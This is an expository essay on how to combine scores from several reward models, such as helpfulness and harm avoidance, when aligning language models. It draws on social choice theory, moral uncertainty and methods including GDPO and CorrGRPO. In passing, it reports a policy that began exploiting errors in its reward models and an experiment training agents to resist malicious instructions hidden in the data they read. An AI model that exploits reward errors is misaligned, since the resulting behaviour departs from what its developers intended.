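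The same paper gives a formula that shows why best-of-n sampling can work without a unit. If no single response is very likely, keeping the best of $n$ multiplies each response's starting probability by a constant and by its share to the power $n-1$. The result is the KL-penalised policy whose reward is the logarithm of the share, with $\beta=n-1$.

Ranks still have a unit, which depends on the starting model. The gap between two responses is the proportion of the starting model's responses that fall between them. If that model rarely writes anything worse than a rude answer, then a rude answer and a dangerous one both rank above almost none of its responses, and training hardly distinguishes them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related objective that uses a response's Borda score against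 a fixed policy, so it also depends on which alternatives the response is compared with.

### How far the formula describes real training

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes ideal training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise approximations of the objective. A real run may also stop long before it reaches the best policy, and then the speed of learning matters.

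Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this speed depends on the variance of the scores among the responses the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives likely responses nearly equal scores can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported this. In some cases, a less accurate reward model with a higher variance worked better than the true reward.

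When the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, the variance is 0.17 for the sum, 0.72 for the minimum and 2.9 for the product. Multiplying the harm-avoidance scores by 5 raises the product's variance to 72. An experiment that compares the rules on raw scores may therefore partly measure how fast each rule trains the model. Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards in their experiments so that differences in scale wouldn't distort the comparison.

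### What each combination requires

The table lists the changes of scale that do not affect the result for a single prompt. Where it allows fewer changes, the scores must contain more information. The columns are based on Beirami and colleagues' formula, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the formula for $\pi^*$. The entries for each rule are deductions from these results rather than published findings. In the last column $\beta$ is fixed, but a developer who readjusts it after every change of unit can use the middle column.

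| Rule | Best of n | Average score | Average score with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $a_i+b\,r_i$: separate offsets, common unit | $a_i+b\,r_i$: separate offsets, common unit | $a_i+r_i$: separate offsets only |
| Minimum | $\phi(r_i)$: one common increasing transformation | $a+b\,r_i$: common offset and unit | $a+r_i$: common offset only |
| Product of positive scores | $b_i r_i$: separate units | $b_i r_i$: separate units | $b_i r_i$, if the factors $b_i$ multiply to 1 |
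| Logarithm of that product | $b_i r_i$: separate units | $b_i r_i$: separate units | $b_i r_i$: separate units |

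## Can normalisation or a reference response make scores comparable?

Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and their unit depends on how consistent the annotators were. Developers can try to adjust for this before combining scores from several reward models. Normalisation sets each model's offset and unit from the spread of its own scores, while a reference response gives each model a fixed level to measure from.

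### Scaling every model from 0 to 1

The simplest normalisation gives each model's worst response to a prompt a 0 and its best response a 1:

$$\hat r_i(y)=\frac{r_i(y)-\min_z r_i(z)}{\max_z r_i(z)-\min_z r_i(z)}$$

Economists call ranking by the sum of these scores relative utilitarianism. The offset cancels in both subtractions and the unit cancels in the division, so a developer can add scores from models whose scales are unrelated. Like the Nash form, relative utilitarianism can do this without following a single model because it uses more than the scores of the two responses being compared. It also uses each model's best and worst scores.

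The drawback is that a third response can change how two others rank. Suppose we add a response E that scores (0, 1), so neither model scores it above any other response.

| Responses compared | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | **1.08** | – |
| A, B, C, E | 1 | **1.5** | 1.42 | 0 |

Adding E changes the winner from C to B. It widens the range of helpfulness from three points to six but leaves the range of harm avoidance at two. A point of harm avoidance is therefore worth 1.5 points of helpfulness without E and 3 with it, and B beats C when a point of harm avoidance is worth more than 2 points of helpfulness.

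According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, Arrow objected to relative utilitarianism because adding an alternative everyone considers worst can change the order at the top of the ranking. His independence of irrelevant alternatives condition rules this out by requiring that the ranking of two options depend only on how people compare those two.

Supporters of relative utilitarianism reply that the independence condition is too strong. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue that to know that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we have to see how both people compare x and y with other things. If preferences are our only evidence, they argue, we have to give up independence. They therefore drop the part of the condition that makes the ranking ignore changes in the intensity of preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule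 that satisfies their weakened version of Arrow's axioms. Karni and Weymark list six such derivations and add a seventh. Schlag (2023) also wants to relax Arrow's restrictions, arguing that context matters, including preferences over alternatives that aren't on offer.

Relative utilitarianism keeps a weaker form of independence, which d'Aspremont and Gevers attribute to Dhillon. Adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing options if everyone values the new one as much as some lottery over them. For example, a response scoring (4.5, 2) is as good on both models as a coin toss between A and B, so adding it does not change the ranges. The condition does not cover E, because no lottery over A, B and C has a helpfulness score of 0.

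The argument about evidence only partly succeeds for reward models. E shows that a three-point gap in helpfulness is smaller than some other gaps in helpfulness. But E also doubles the exchange rate between helpfulness and avoiding harm, although it provides no evidence about how much one matters compared with the other.

### Equal say for rival moral theories

Philosophers have a similar problem with people who are unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to score each option by every theory and take an average, weighted by how probable the person thinks each theory is. But if each theory's scale has an arbitrary unit, the average is arbitrary too. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a normalisation that gives equally probable theories an "equal say". They argue for dividing by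 the standard deviation, which makes every theory's scores have the same variance:

$$\hat r_i(y)=\frac{r_i(y)-\operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{std}(r_i)}$$

Their main example against range normalisation is Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The second theory sorts almost all acts into permissible and forbidden, so this lie is at the bottom of its range. The bottom of the utilitarian range is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation treats the two as equally bad, which makes her family's deaths count for so little that Sophie has to tell the truth even if she gives the second theory a probability of 0.000001%.

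Pass-or-fail rewards cause the same trouble. Suppose 50 of 100 responses pass a format check and score 1, while the rest score 0. On harm avoidance, 49 responses score 4.5, another 49 score 5.5, and the last two score 0 and 10. After range normalisation, passing the format check counts ten times as much as the usual one-point difference in harm avoidance, because the two outliers widen the harm-avoidance range to ten points. After variance normalisation, passing counts 1.7 times as much as that difference.

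MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. The first treats a theory's scores for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option the same can't affect the decision, so the distance from the nearest such point is a natural measure of influence. That nearest point gives every option the theory's mean score, which makes the distance

$$\sqrt{\sum_y \big(r_i(y)-\operatorname{mean}(r_i)\big)^2},$$

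or $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation. Equal influence then means equal variance. This depends on measuring distance in the ordinary, Euclidean way. If distance meant the largest difference on any single option, the argument would favour range normalisation.

The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose a theory's probability rises very slightly, and we know nothing about how the rest of the probability is divided. The chance that this changes the decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between them according to the theory. The improvement by the theory's standards is proportional to the same gap. The product of the two is therefore proportional to the squared gap, and the average squared gap between two options is twice the variance. Someone who cares only about the chance of changing the decision would equalise the average absolute gap rather than the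 variance.

These arguments narrow the choice of normalisation but do not settle it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator, says that the joint work failed in a certain sense, because no normalisation clearly stood out. It adds that any normalisation that satisfies Arrow's independence condition must either violate the Pareto principle or make one theory a dictator.

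Variance normalisation doesn't satisfy that condition. The normalised sums for A, B and C are −0.03, −0.07 and 0.10, so C comes first. With E included, they are 0.25, 0.99 and 0.91, and B comes first. Repeating a response can also change the order. If B appears three times in a group with one A and one C, it moves above A, although it was below A when each appeared once. The copies would not affect range normalisation.

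### Should principles have an equal say?

Giving theories equal say appeals to someone who doesn't know which one is right and doesn't want to favour one by accident. A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless isn't choosing between rival theories, and may think that avoiding harm should usually count for more. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related objection, that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to how theories really compare.

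They distinguish three possible purposes for a normalisation: describing how the scales truly compare, correcting a true comparison that gives some theories too much power, and providing a common scale where none exists. The first purpose has no support for Bradley-Terry scores trained on separate comparisons, because nothing in the data makes one standard deviation of helpfulness equal in value to one of harm avoidance. The third purpose is more modest and easier to defend. Once the scores are normalised, the developer can multiply them by weights that set how much a typical difference on each principle matters.

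What counts as typical depends on which responses are included. MacAskill and colleagues call a normalisation narrow if it adjusts the theories separately for each decision, and broad if it uses one adjustment across all decisions. They reject narrow normalisation for two reasons.

Narrow normalisation has two problems. The first is that it produces cycles. When only two responses are on offer, every narrow method gives the higher-scoring response the same lead under each model, so with equal weights the response that most models score higher wins. Suppose three models rank P, Q and R from worst to best in the orders P, Q, R, then Q, R, P, then R, P, Q. Then Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R, each by two models to one. The second problem is that narrow normalisation removes differences in stakes. If the responses to a cooking question differ by 0.1 points on harm avoidance and the responses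 to a question about medication differ by 4, it makes the two differences equal.

A broad version for reward models would divide by the square root of

$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_y\, r_i(x,y)\big],$$

the average over prompts of the variance among responses to the same prompt. The free offset for each prompt drops out because the variance never compares different prompts, and the medication question keeps its larger gap. MacAskill and colleagues concede that a person applying a broad method would rarely know the whole range of options. Developers are better placed, since they can sample responses to thousands of prompts. They still have to assume that a point on one model means the same for every prompt.

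### GRPO and GDPO: the spread among a few samples

Common training methods normalise narrowly. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each, then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and normalise the total $R(y)=\sum_i r_i(y)$:

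$$A_{\text{GRPO}}(y)=\frac{R(y)-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA object that this discards information. Take two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, although the better response now succeeds on both counts. Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward before adding:

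$$A_{\text{GDPO}}(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r_i(y)-\operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{std}(r_i)}$$

A last step rescales these sums across the whole training batch to keep their size stable. Before that step, totals of 0 and 2 in the example now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1.

The two formulas also trade principles off differently. GRPO ranks the responses in a group by their raw total, so it needs a common unit across reward models, just as the plain sum does. GDPO lets the offset and unit differ for every model and every prompt, but it treats one standard deviation among the sampled responses as equally important on every principle.

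That assumption fails most clearly when the samples barely differ. Here are four invented responses that are almost equally harmless.

| Response | Helpfulness | Avoiding harm | Raw sum | GDPO advantage before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4.9 | **10.9** | −0.34 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 10 | **0.89** |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 3 | 5 | 8 | −0.66 |

In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of annotators would call the second response less harmful than the first, while about 73% would call the first more helpful. GDPO still makes the first response less likely, because 0.1 is large compared with the other differences in harm avoidance among the four responses. If all four were equally harmful, harm would have no effect.

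The relative weight of the rewards also changes during training. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses and half of them pass a pass-or-fail check. A pass then scores 1.9 standard deviations above a fail. Once the policy has improved and only one response in 16 fails, the gap is 4 standard deviations. The check now counts about twice as much as before, although nobody chose to give it more weight.

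Liu and colleagues still report better results with GDPO than with GRPO on their tool-calling task. Averaged over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as some developers do, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted responses.

For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% after GDPO and exceeded the limit in 6.5% of its responses. After GRPO, it scored 23.1% and exceeded the limit in 10.8%. Before training, it had scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its responses, so GDPO shortened the reasoning with almost no loss of accuracy.

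These rewards come from explicit checks, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to learned reward models. Other comparisons are less favourable. Liang and colleagues, who describe GDPO as "a form of implicit reward weighting", compared it with GRPO on summed rewards in science-question experiments. GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 0.1 points higher with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 0.7 points lower with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

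Liu and colleagues found that explicit weights didn't reliably control the trade-off either. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The length reward was much easier to earn, so the model learned it first whatever its weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and it prioritises correctness directly rather than through a weight. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

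### CorrGRPO: same trade-off, different step size

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change only the denominator of GRPO. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a wide range can dominate it. In one of their examples with three rewards, the variance of a single reward makes up 91% of the sum. They replace each covariance with the correlation $\rho_{ij}$, which always lies between −1 and 1:

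$$A_{\text{CorrGRPO}}(y)=\frac{R(y)-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}}}$$

The numerator is still the raw total minus its mean. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt, the reward part of the update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. Here are the advantages when the policy has written A, B and C once each.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
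| GRPO | **1** | −1 | 0 |
| GDPO, before the last step | −0.03 | −0.07 | **0.10** |
| CorrGRPO | **5.5** | −5.5 | 0 |

CorrGRPO does not make one model's points comparable with another's, and it needs slightly more information than GRPO. Doubling every score on every model leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but doubles CorrGRPO's, so under CorrGRPO the size of a point affects how far the policy moves.

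The 5.5 arises because helpfulness and harm avoidance are almost perfectly opposed in this group, with a correlation of −0.996. The correlations nearly cancel in the denominator, which makes the update very large. Training limits the damage by clipping how far a single update can move the policy. But the method pushes hardest on prompts where the principles conflict, and an arbitrary exchange rate does the most harm on those prompts.

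CorrGRPO mostly did better than GRPO in the experiments. On code, with seven weighted rewards for things like running without errors and passing every test, the 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Another task trained agents to complete a user's request while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

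CorrGRPO ranks the samples for each prompt exactly as GRPO does, so these gains must come from the size of the updates and how the method spreads them over prompts, not from a better balance between principles. Hu and colleagues suggest that the policy also keeps more variety in its responses and so explores for longer.

### Measuring from a reference response

Normalisation never tells us whether a response is good, only how it compares with the others in its group. A reference response can supply a level. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues worked out a method of this kind for Bradley-Terry scores in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which appeared in 2024. They call a response good on a principle if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference. The combined reward is

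$$u(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's score on model $i$. They name this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation, sigmoid being another word for the logistic function.

Subtracting the reference's score removes the free offset, as subtracting the fallback's score does in the Nash form. The logistic function then turns the difference into the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. The endpoints of this probability have fixed meanings, since at 0 the response never wins and at 1 it always wins. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks responses by the product of the probabilities.

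The reference makes a difference to some rules and none to others:

- **Sum of scores.** The free offsets cancel anyway, so subtracting the reference leaves the ranking as it was. In the 2024 experiments, centring alone didn't change the results of training.
- **Minimum.** The lowest centred score no longer depends on free offsets. Taking the lowest win probability gives the same ranking.
- **Product.** Centred scores can be negative, so multiplying them directly still fails. Win probabilities are always positive, and the product is well defined even for responses worse than the reference, which the Nash form can't rank.

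Wang and colleagues also tried the logarithm and logistic function without centring, and performance got worse. We should expect this, because a fixed zero means something different for each prompt.

Unlike adding raw scores, multiplying win probabilities penalises lopsided responses. In one example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both of two principles, while another wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the products of their win probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores 1.8 times as high.

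How strongly the method favours balance depends on where the references lie. If a response scores far below them, $\log\sigma(z)$ is close to $z$, so the method ranks responses like the plain sum. If it scores far above them, $\log\sigma(z)$ is close to $-e^{-z}$, so the ranking matches that of the soft minimum from an earlier section with $\beta=1$.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on small models, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both principles. The transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. The gap was largest when training moved the policy far from its starting point, by which stage the one trained on raw scores had begun to exploit errors in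 the reward models. The measure of success suits the method, though, because both depend on whether a response passes a threshold on every principle. A developer who would accept a little less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum's results.

Liang and colleagues (2026) use a related method. They apply the logistic function to GDPO-style advantages and take the geometric mean over the rewards to find responses that fail on any one of them. The group's average replaces the reference, so a value of 0.5 means only that a response is typical of its group, and the group's responses may all be dangerous.

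### What a reference leaves open

With a reference, the developer no longer has to worry about an offset that nobody chose, but must choose a level for each principle. The table gives the product of win probabilities for A, B and C with three choices of reference score.

| Reference scores for helpfulness and avoiding harm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.31** |
| 4 and 0 | **0.64** | 0.26 | 0.46 |
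| 2 and 3 | 0.12 | **0.37** | 0.33 |

Any of the three can win, and the minimum picks the same winner in each row. Lowering the reference for harm avoidance makes that principle easy to satisfy, so helpfulness determines the winner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference acts like a weight. For best-of-n sampling, where equal weights had worked best for the raw scores, they set both references at the starting model's median. For reinforcement learning, where the best weight on helpfulness was 0.6, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. When they trained on harmlessness alone, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference.

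People can read the stock refusal and judge how safe it is, but a median score doesn't by itself show how good a response is. If a starting model usually answers safely but unhelpfully, its median is good for safety and poor for helpfulness, yet the method treats the two medians as equal levels. On a prompt that draws out dangerous answers more than half the time, even a response that beats the median can be dangerous. To justify comparing levels, a developer has to judge that the references are equally good by their respective principles.

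The unit also remains a problem. Suppose the references score 2 and 3, as in the last row, and less consistent annotators halve all the harm scores, including the reference's. C's product rises from 0.33 to 0.39 while B's stays at 0.37, so C wins even though nobody's opinion about harm has changed. The method therefore works with separate offsets for each model and prompt, but it assumes that annotator noise means the same on every principle.

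The method assumes that judgements on different principles are independent, but Wang and colleagues also point out that separate reward models can't show whether they are. If everyone who approved of a response on the harder principle also approved of it on the easier one, the probability of approval on both would be the lower of the two probabilities. Aiming for a response that is good on every principle would then mean using the minimum instead of the product.

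### Fixing the unit with a second reference

A developer who doesn't trust the noise to set the unit could use two reference responses for each prompt, a poor one $f$ and a good one $g$, and measure every score on the scale between them:

$$\frac{r_i(y)-r_i(f)}{r_i(g)-r_i(f)}$$

Both the offset and the unit cancel, as they do in range normalisation. But $f$ and $g$ stay the same whatever else the policy writes, so adding E could no longer move B ahead of C. D'Aspremont and Gevers make a similar point in defence of relative utilitarianism, saying that Arrow's criticism is much weaker if the worst imaginable outcome is always among the options.

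The sum, the minimum and the product of positive values are well defined on this scale, but each depends on a judgement that the comparisons don't provide. The sum requires the step from $f$ to $g$ to matter equally on every principle, unless weights correct for the difference. The minimum requires equal values to mean equally good levels across principles, all along the scale. The product requires $f$ to be a complete failure on every principle, and any response worse than $f$ gets a negative value, which brings back the problem with negative numbers.

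The two references should also be fairly close in quality, because comparisons measure large gaps poorly and any error in this gap carries over to every score.

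## What can be done if the principles cannot be compared?

Even with two reference responses, someone has to judge that the step between them matters as much for helpfulness as for avoiding harm. That judgement can be correct only if the two principles share some kind of scale. Philosophers have debated whether rival moral theories share one, and economists have proved that a rule can do little without one.

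### Do moral theories share a scale?

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. For example, Alice could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. Each theory she takes seriously rates her options by their "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing them. A theory here can also represent a single moral consideration, so the analysis covers principles such as avoiding harm.

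MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right method depends on how much information the theories provide, and they work out three cases.

| What the theories provide | Proposed method |
|---|---|
| Meaningful intervals and a common unit | Maximise expected choiceworthiness |
| Meaningful intervals but no common unit | Normalise each theory's variance first |
| Only an order of the options | Use the Borda count, which scores options by their rank |

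The expected choiceworthiness of option $y$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,r_i(y),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability Alice gives to theory $i$ and $r_i(y)$ is that theory's score for the option. This is a weighted sum with probabilities as weights, so it needs a common unit but no comparison of levels. Theories that allow both kinds of comparison are "fully comparable".

One argument for comparisons is that people seem to make them. Jane, another of the book's examples, can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy both equally. She doubts that animal welfare matters morally but thinks it might. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so she can choose it without comparing the views. If she would enjoy the foie gras slightly more, many people would still advise the risotto, because a possible serious wrong outweighs a trivial pleasure. That advice compares the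 stakes across the two views. It seems to make sense because the views differ only about animals, so Jane's pleasure can serve as a common unit.

Shared content doesn't always fix the unit, though. Total utilitarianism judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. The two theories rank outcomes identically for any fixed population size, so we might choose a size and equate their units there. If we choose a population of one, the average theory has almost no influence in a world of 8 billion people. If we choose 8 billion, it has 8 billion times the influence of the total theory in a world of one. Neither theory specifies which size to use.

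Theories that value different things have even less in common. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a utilitarian theory that counts the people harmed and a deontological (rule-based) theory that measures how far the agent caused the harm. They see no objectively correct way to convert one measure into the other. But they concede that people seem able to handle such trade-offs, so a common scale may exist but be hard to find.

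Principles are easier to compare than moral theories in one respect. A utilitarian rejects the deontologist's reasons, but a developer can accept both helpfulness and avoiding harm, and judge directly whether one response is better overall. In Roberts's terms, the exchange rate between two such principles is more likely to be unavailable than meaningless. However, some principles may have no exchange rate. Someone who thinks a model must never help build a biological weapon won't accept that any amount of helpfulness could make up for doing so.

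### The dictatorship theorem

If the scores have no common scale, Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that ranks the responses for every possible table of scores (universal domain) and meets three conditions from earlier sections. These are weak Pareto (a response that scores higher than another on every model also ranks higher), independence (only the scores of responses $y$ and $z$ affect how they rank relative to each other) and invariance to separate increasing transformations of each model's scores.

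If there are at least three responses, one model $d$ dictates the ranking wherever it has a strict preference:

$$r_d(y)>r_d(z)\ \Longrightarrow\ y\succ z,$$

whatever the other models' scores. Sen proved in 1970 that the result also holds for separate interval scales.

The proof in d'Aspremont and Gevers starts from the earlier result that free offsets require a weighted sum. Suppose the rule ranks A above B in the running example, where A leads by three points on helpfulness and trails by two on avoiding harm. The ranking has to stay the same if we multiply the harm-avoidance scores by any positive number $\beta$, so the weights must satisfy

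$$3w_1\ \ge\ 2\beta w_2\quad\text{for every }\beta>0.$$

If $w_2$ is positive, however small, a large enough $\beta$ makes the right-hand side exceed the left. So $w_2$ must be zero, and helpfulness alone determines the ranking. If the rule ranks B above A, the same argument makes $w_1$ zero. Interval information doesn't help, because we would need a third response to fix the unit, and independence excludes it.

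### Which condition could a developer give up?

Restricting the rule to the actual scores does little to avoid Arrow's result. A developer has one set of trained models and may not care about score tables that never come up, but Roberts notes that a version of the result needs no hypothetical tables if the options are numerous and varied enough. A language model can write so many responses that almost any pattern of leads and deficits could turn up among some three of them.

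Abandoning weak Pareto doesn't help either. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe a 1995 result by Krause, who dropped this condition but still required responses with identical scores to tie. The models still apply in a fixed order of priority. The only new options are to ignore some models and to count others in reverse, so that, for example, a higher score for avoiding harm would lower a response's rank.

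Some developers might accept a dictator. If harm avoidance is the dictator, the ranking is B, C, A, and helpfulness matters only when two responses are equally harmless. This rule suits an absolute prohibition. But trained networks rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so helpfulness would almost never affect the ranking, and a difference of 0.001 in harm avoidance would outweigh any difference in helpfulness.

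Treating the models alike does not solve the problem if the rule compares responses by their own scores. Anonymity requires (0, 10) to tie with (10, 0). If we multiply the helpfulness scores by 0.6, and multiply the harm-avoidance scores by 0.9 and add 1, then (0, 10) stays the same and (10, 0) becomes (6, 1), which is A. The rescaling must preserve the tie, so A ties with (0, 10). Other rescalings that leave (0, 10) unchanged turn (10, 0) into B, C or (9, 9), so all of these responses tie, even though (9, 9) is better than A, B and C on both models. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that every response ties with every other under these conditions.

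Independence is the condition that developers most often give up, sometimes without noticing. Normalisation and Nash's bargaining formula both avoid dictatorship by dropping independence. As a result, the ranking depends on the sampled responses under normalisation, and on the choice of fallback under Nash's formula.

### Are comparisons necessary after all?

In the 1970s, several social choice theorists concluded that a rule must either compare people's welfare or have a dictator. Baccelli (2022) reports in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that most specialists now reject this view. The Borda count works with a separate ordinal scale for each person, and range normalisation works with a separate interval scale for each person. Neither rule has a dictator or assumes that one person's welfare is comparable with another's, and the only one of Arrow's conditions they violate is independence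 of irrelevant alternatives.

Baccelli questions whether we must choose between comparability and independence. If scores are positive and each model has a meaningful zero, the product satisfies independence even when each model has its own unit, and it still avoids a dictator. This works because the ratio of two scores on one model is a pure number, which we can compare with a ratio on another model.

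Dividing one interval by another also gives a pure number. C lies one third of the way from the lowest helpfulness score to the highest, and three quarters of the way up the range for avoiding harm. Changing either model's offset or unit leaves both fractions the same, so they can be meaningfully compared. Range normalisation adds up such fractions. The Borda count instead compares the number of responses that each model ranks below a given response.

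Baccelli therefore revises the old claim, arguing that a rule that respects Pareto and has no dictator must compare either welfare or some other information about each person. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the claim still identifies what the escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common. Dropping independence helps only because it allows more information to be compared.

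A developer can't use the revised claim to determine which comparisons are morally relevant, and Baccelli deliberately leaves that question aside. C's score of three quarters on harm avoidance is meaningful, but it is compatible with all three responses being dangerous or all three being safe.

### Ranks and near-copies

The Borda count is the natural choice for a developer who trusts only the order of each model's scores. Each model gives a response one point for every response it scores lower, and the response with the most points wins. On helpfulness, A gets 2 points, C gets 1 and B gets 0. On avoiding harm, B gets 2, C gets 1 and A gets 0. All three tie with 2 points.

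Suppose the policy then writes a fourth response that is almost identical to one of the three but slightly worse on both models.

| Responses compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With a slightly worse version of A | **4** | 3 | 3 |
| With a slightly worse version of B | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| With a slightly worse version of C | 3 | 3 | **4** |

Adding an inferior copy of any one response makes that response win. For example, if a copy of A ranks just below A on both models, A gains two points while B and C gain one each.

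A developer could instead count how many responses from a fixed reference set each response beats on each principle, then add the counts. Sampling new responses would not change how two responses compare, but the choice of reference set would determine how the principles trade off. Suppose A is more helpful than B, but B is better at avoiding harm. If 30 reference responses lie between them on helpfulness and only 10 on avoiding harm, A gets the higher total. Ranks also don't measure how much is at stake.

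### Voting between theories in a grid world

Ecoffet and Lehman brought the problem of incomparable theories into reinforcement learning. They trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Under their utilitarian theory, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X, where X is the number of people on the main track. Under their deontological theory, diverting also scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0, because the agent causes harm only by intervening.

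Expected choiceworthiness depends on an arbitrary unit. With five people on the track, it favours diverting the trolley if the probability of utilitarianism is above 20%. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried a "boosted" deontology that scores diverting at −10. The boosted version represents the same preferences, but it raises the threshold to about 71%.

They therefore looked for methods that would give each theory influence in proportion to its probability, whatever its scale. In the first, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode and can spend them for or against actions. The votes count in proportion to the theory's probability. A separate learning agent casts each theory's votes and tries to get the best outcome by that theory's standards. (Unlike Nash's bargaining formula, this method has no fallback, and takes its name from the equilibrium between competing agents.)

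When the agent had only one decision to make, both theories cast all their votes for their favourite action, so the more probable theory won even if the choice mattered little under that theory and a lot under the other. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the theories sometimes saved votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

A version with three actions showed a second flaw. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

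| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting is an attractive compromise because it is nearly the best action under the utilitarian theory and avoids the worst action under the deontological theory. Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts.

The second method, variance voting, replaces strategic votes with each theory's actual scores, after normalising their variance across the situations the agent meets. It took account of the stakes and found the compromise, but it violated independence. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, scored at −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological one. Although the agent never chose this action, adding it widened the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that their other differences counted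 for less, and in many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected.

Picking one theory by lottery for each decision would avoid Arrow's theorem, because no theory is chosen in advance to settle every decision. But this method can't choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. It is also dangerous when an agent makes many decisions. If a theory with a probability of 0.1% favours a catastrophic action, the chance that the lottery picks that theory at least once in 1,000 decisions is about 63%.

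Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that several methods are probably reasonable, each with different faults, and don't recommend one. They ran each variant only once, in very simple environments, and some of the Nash voting runs were unstable. But the failures follow largely from how the methods work, so we should expect them in larger systems too. With GDPO, for example, one unusually bad sample can shrink the influence of the other differences in that reward in the same way.

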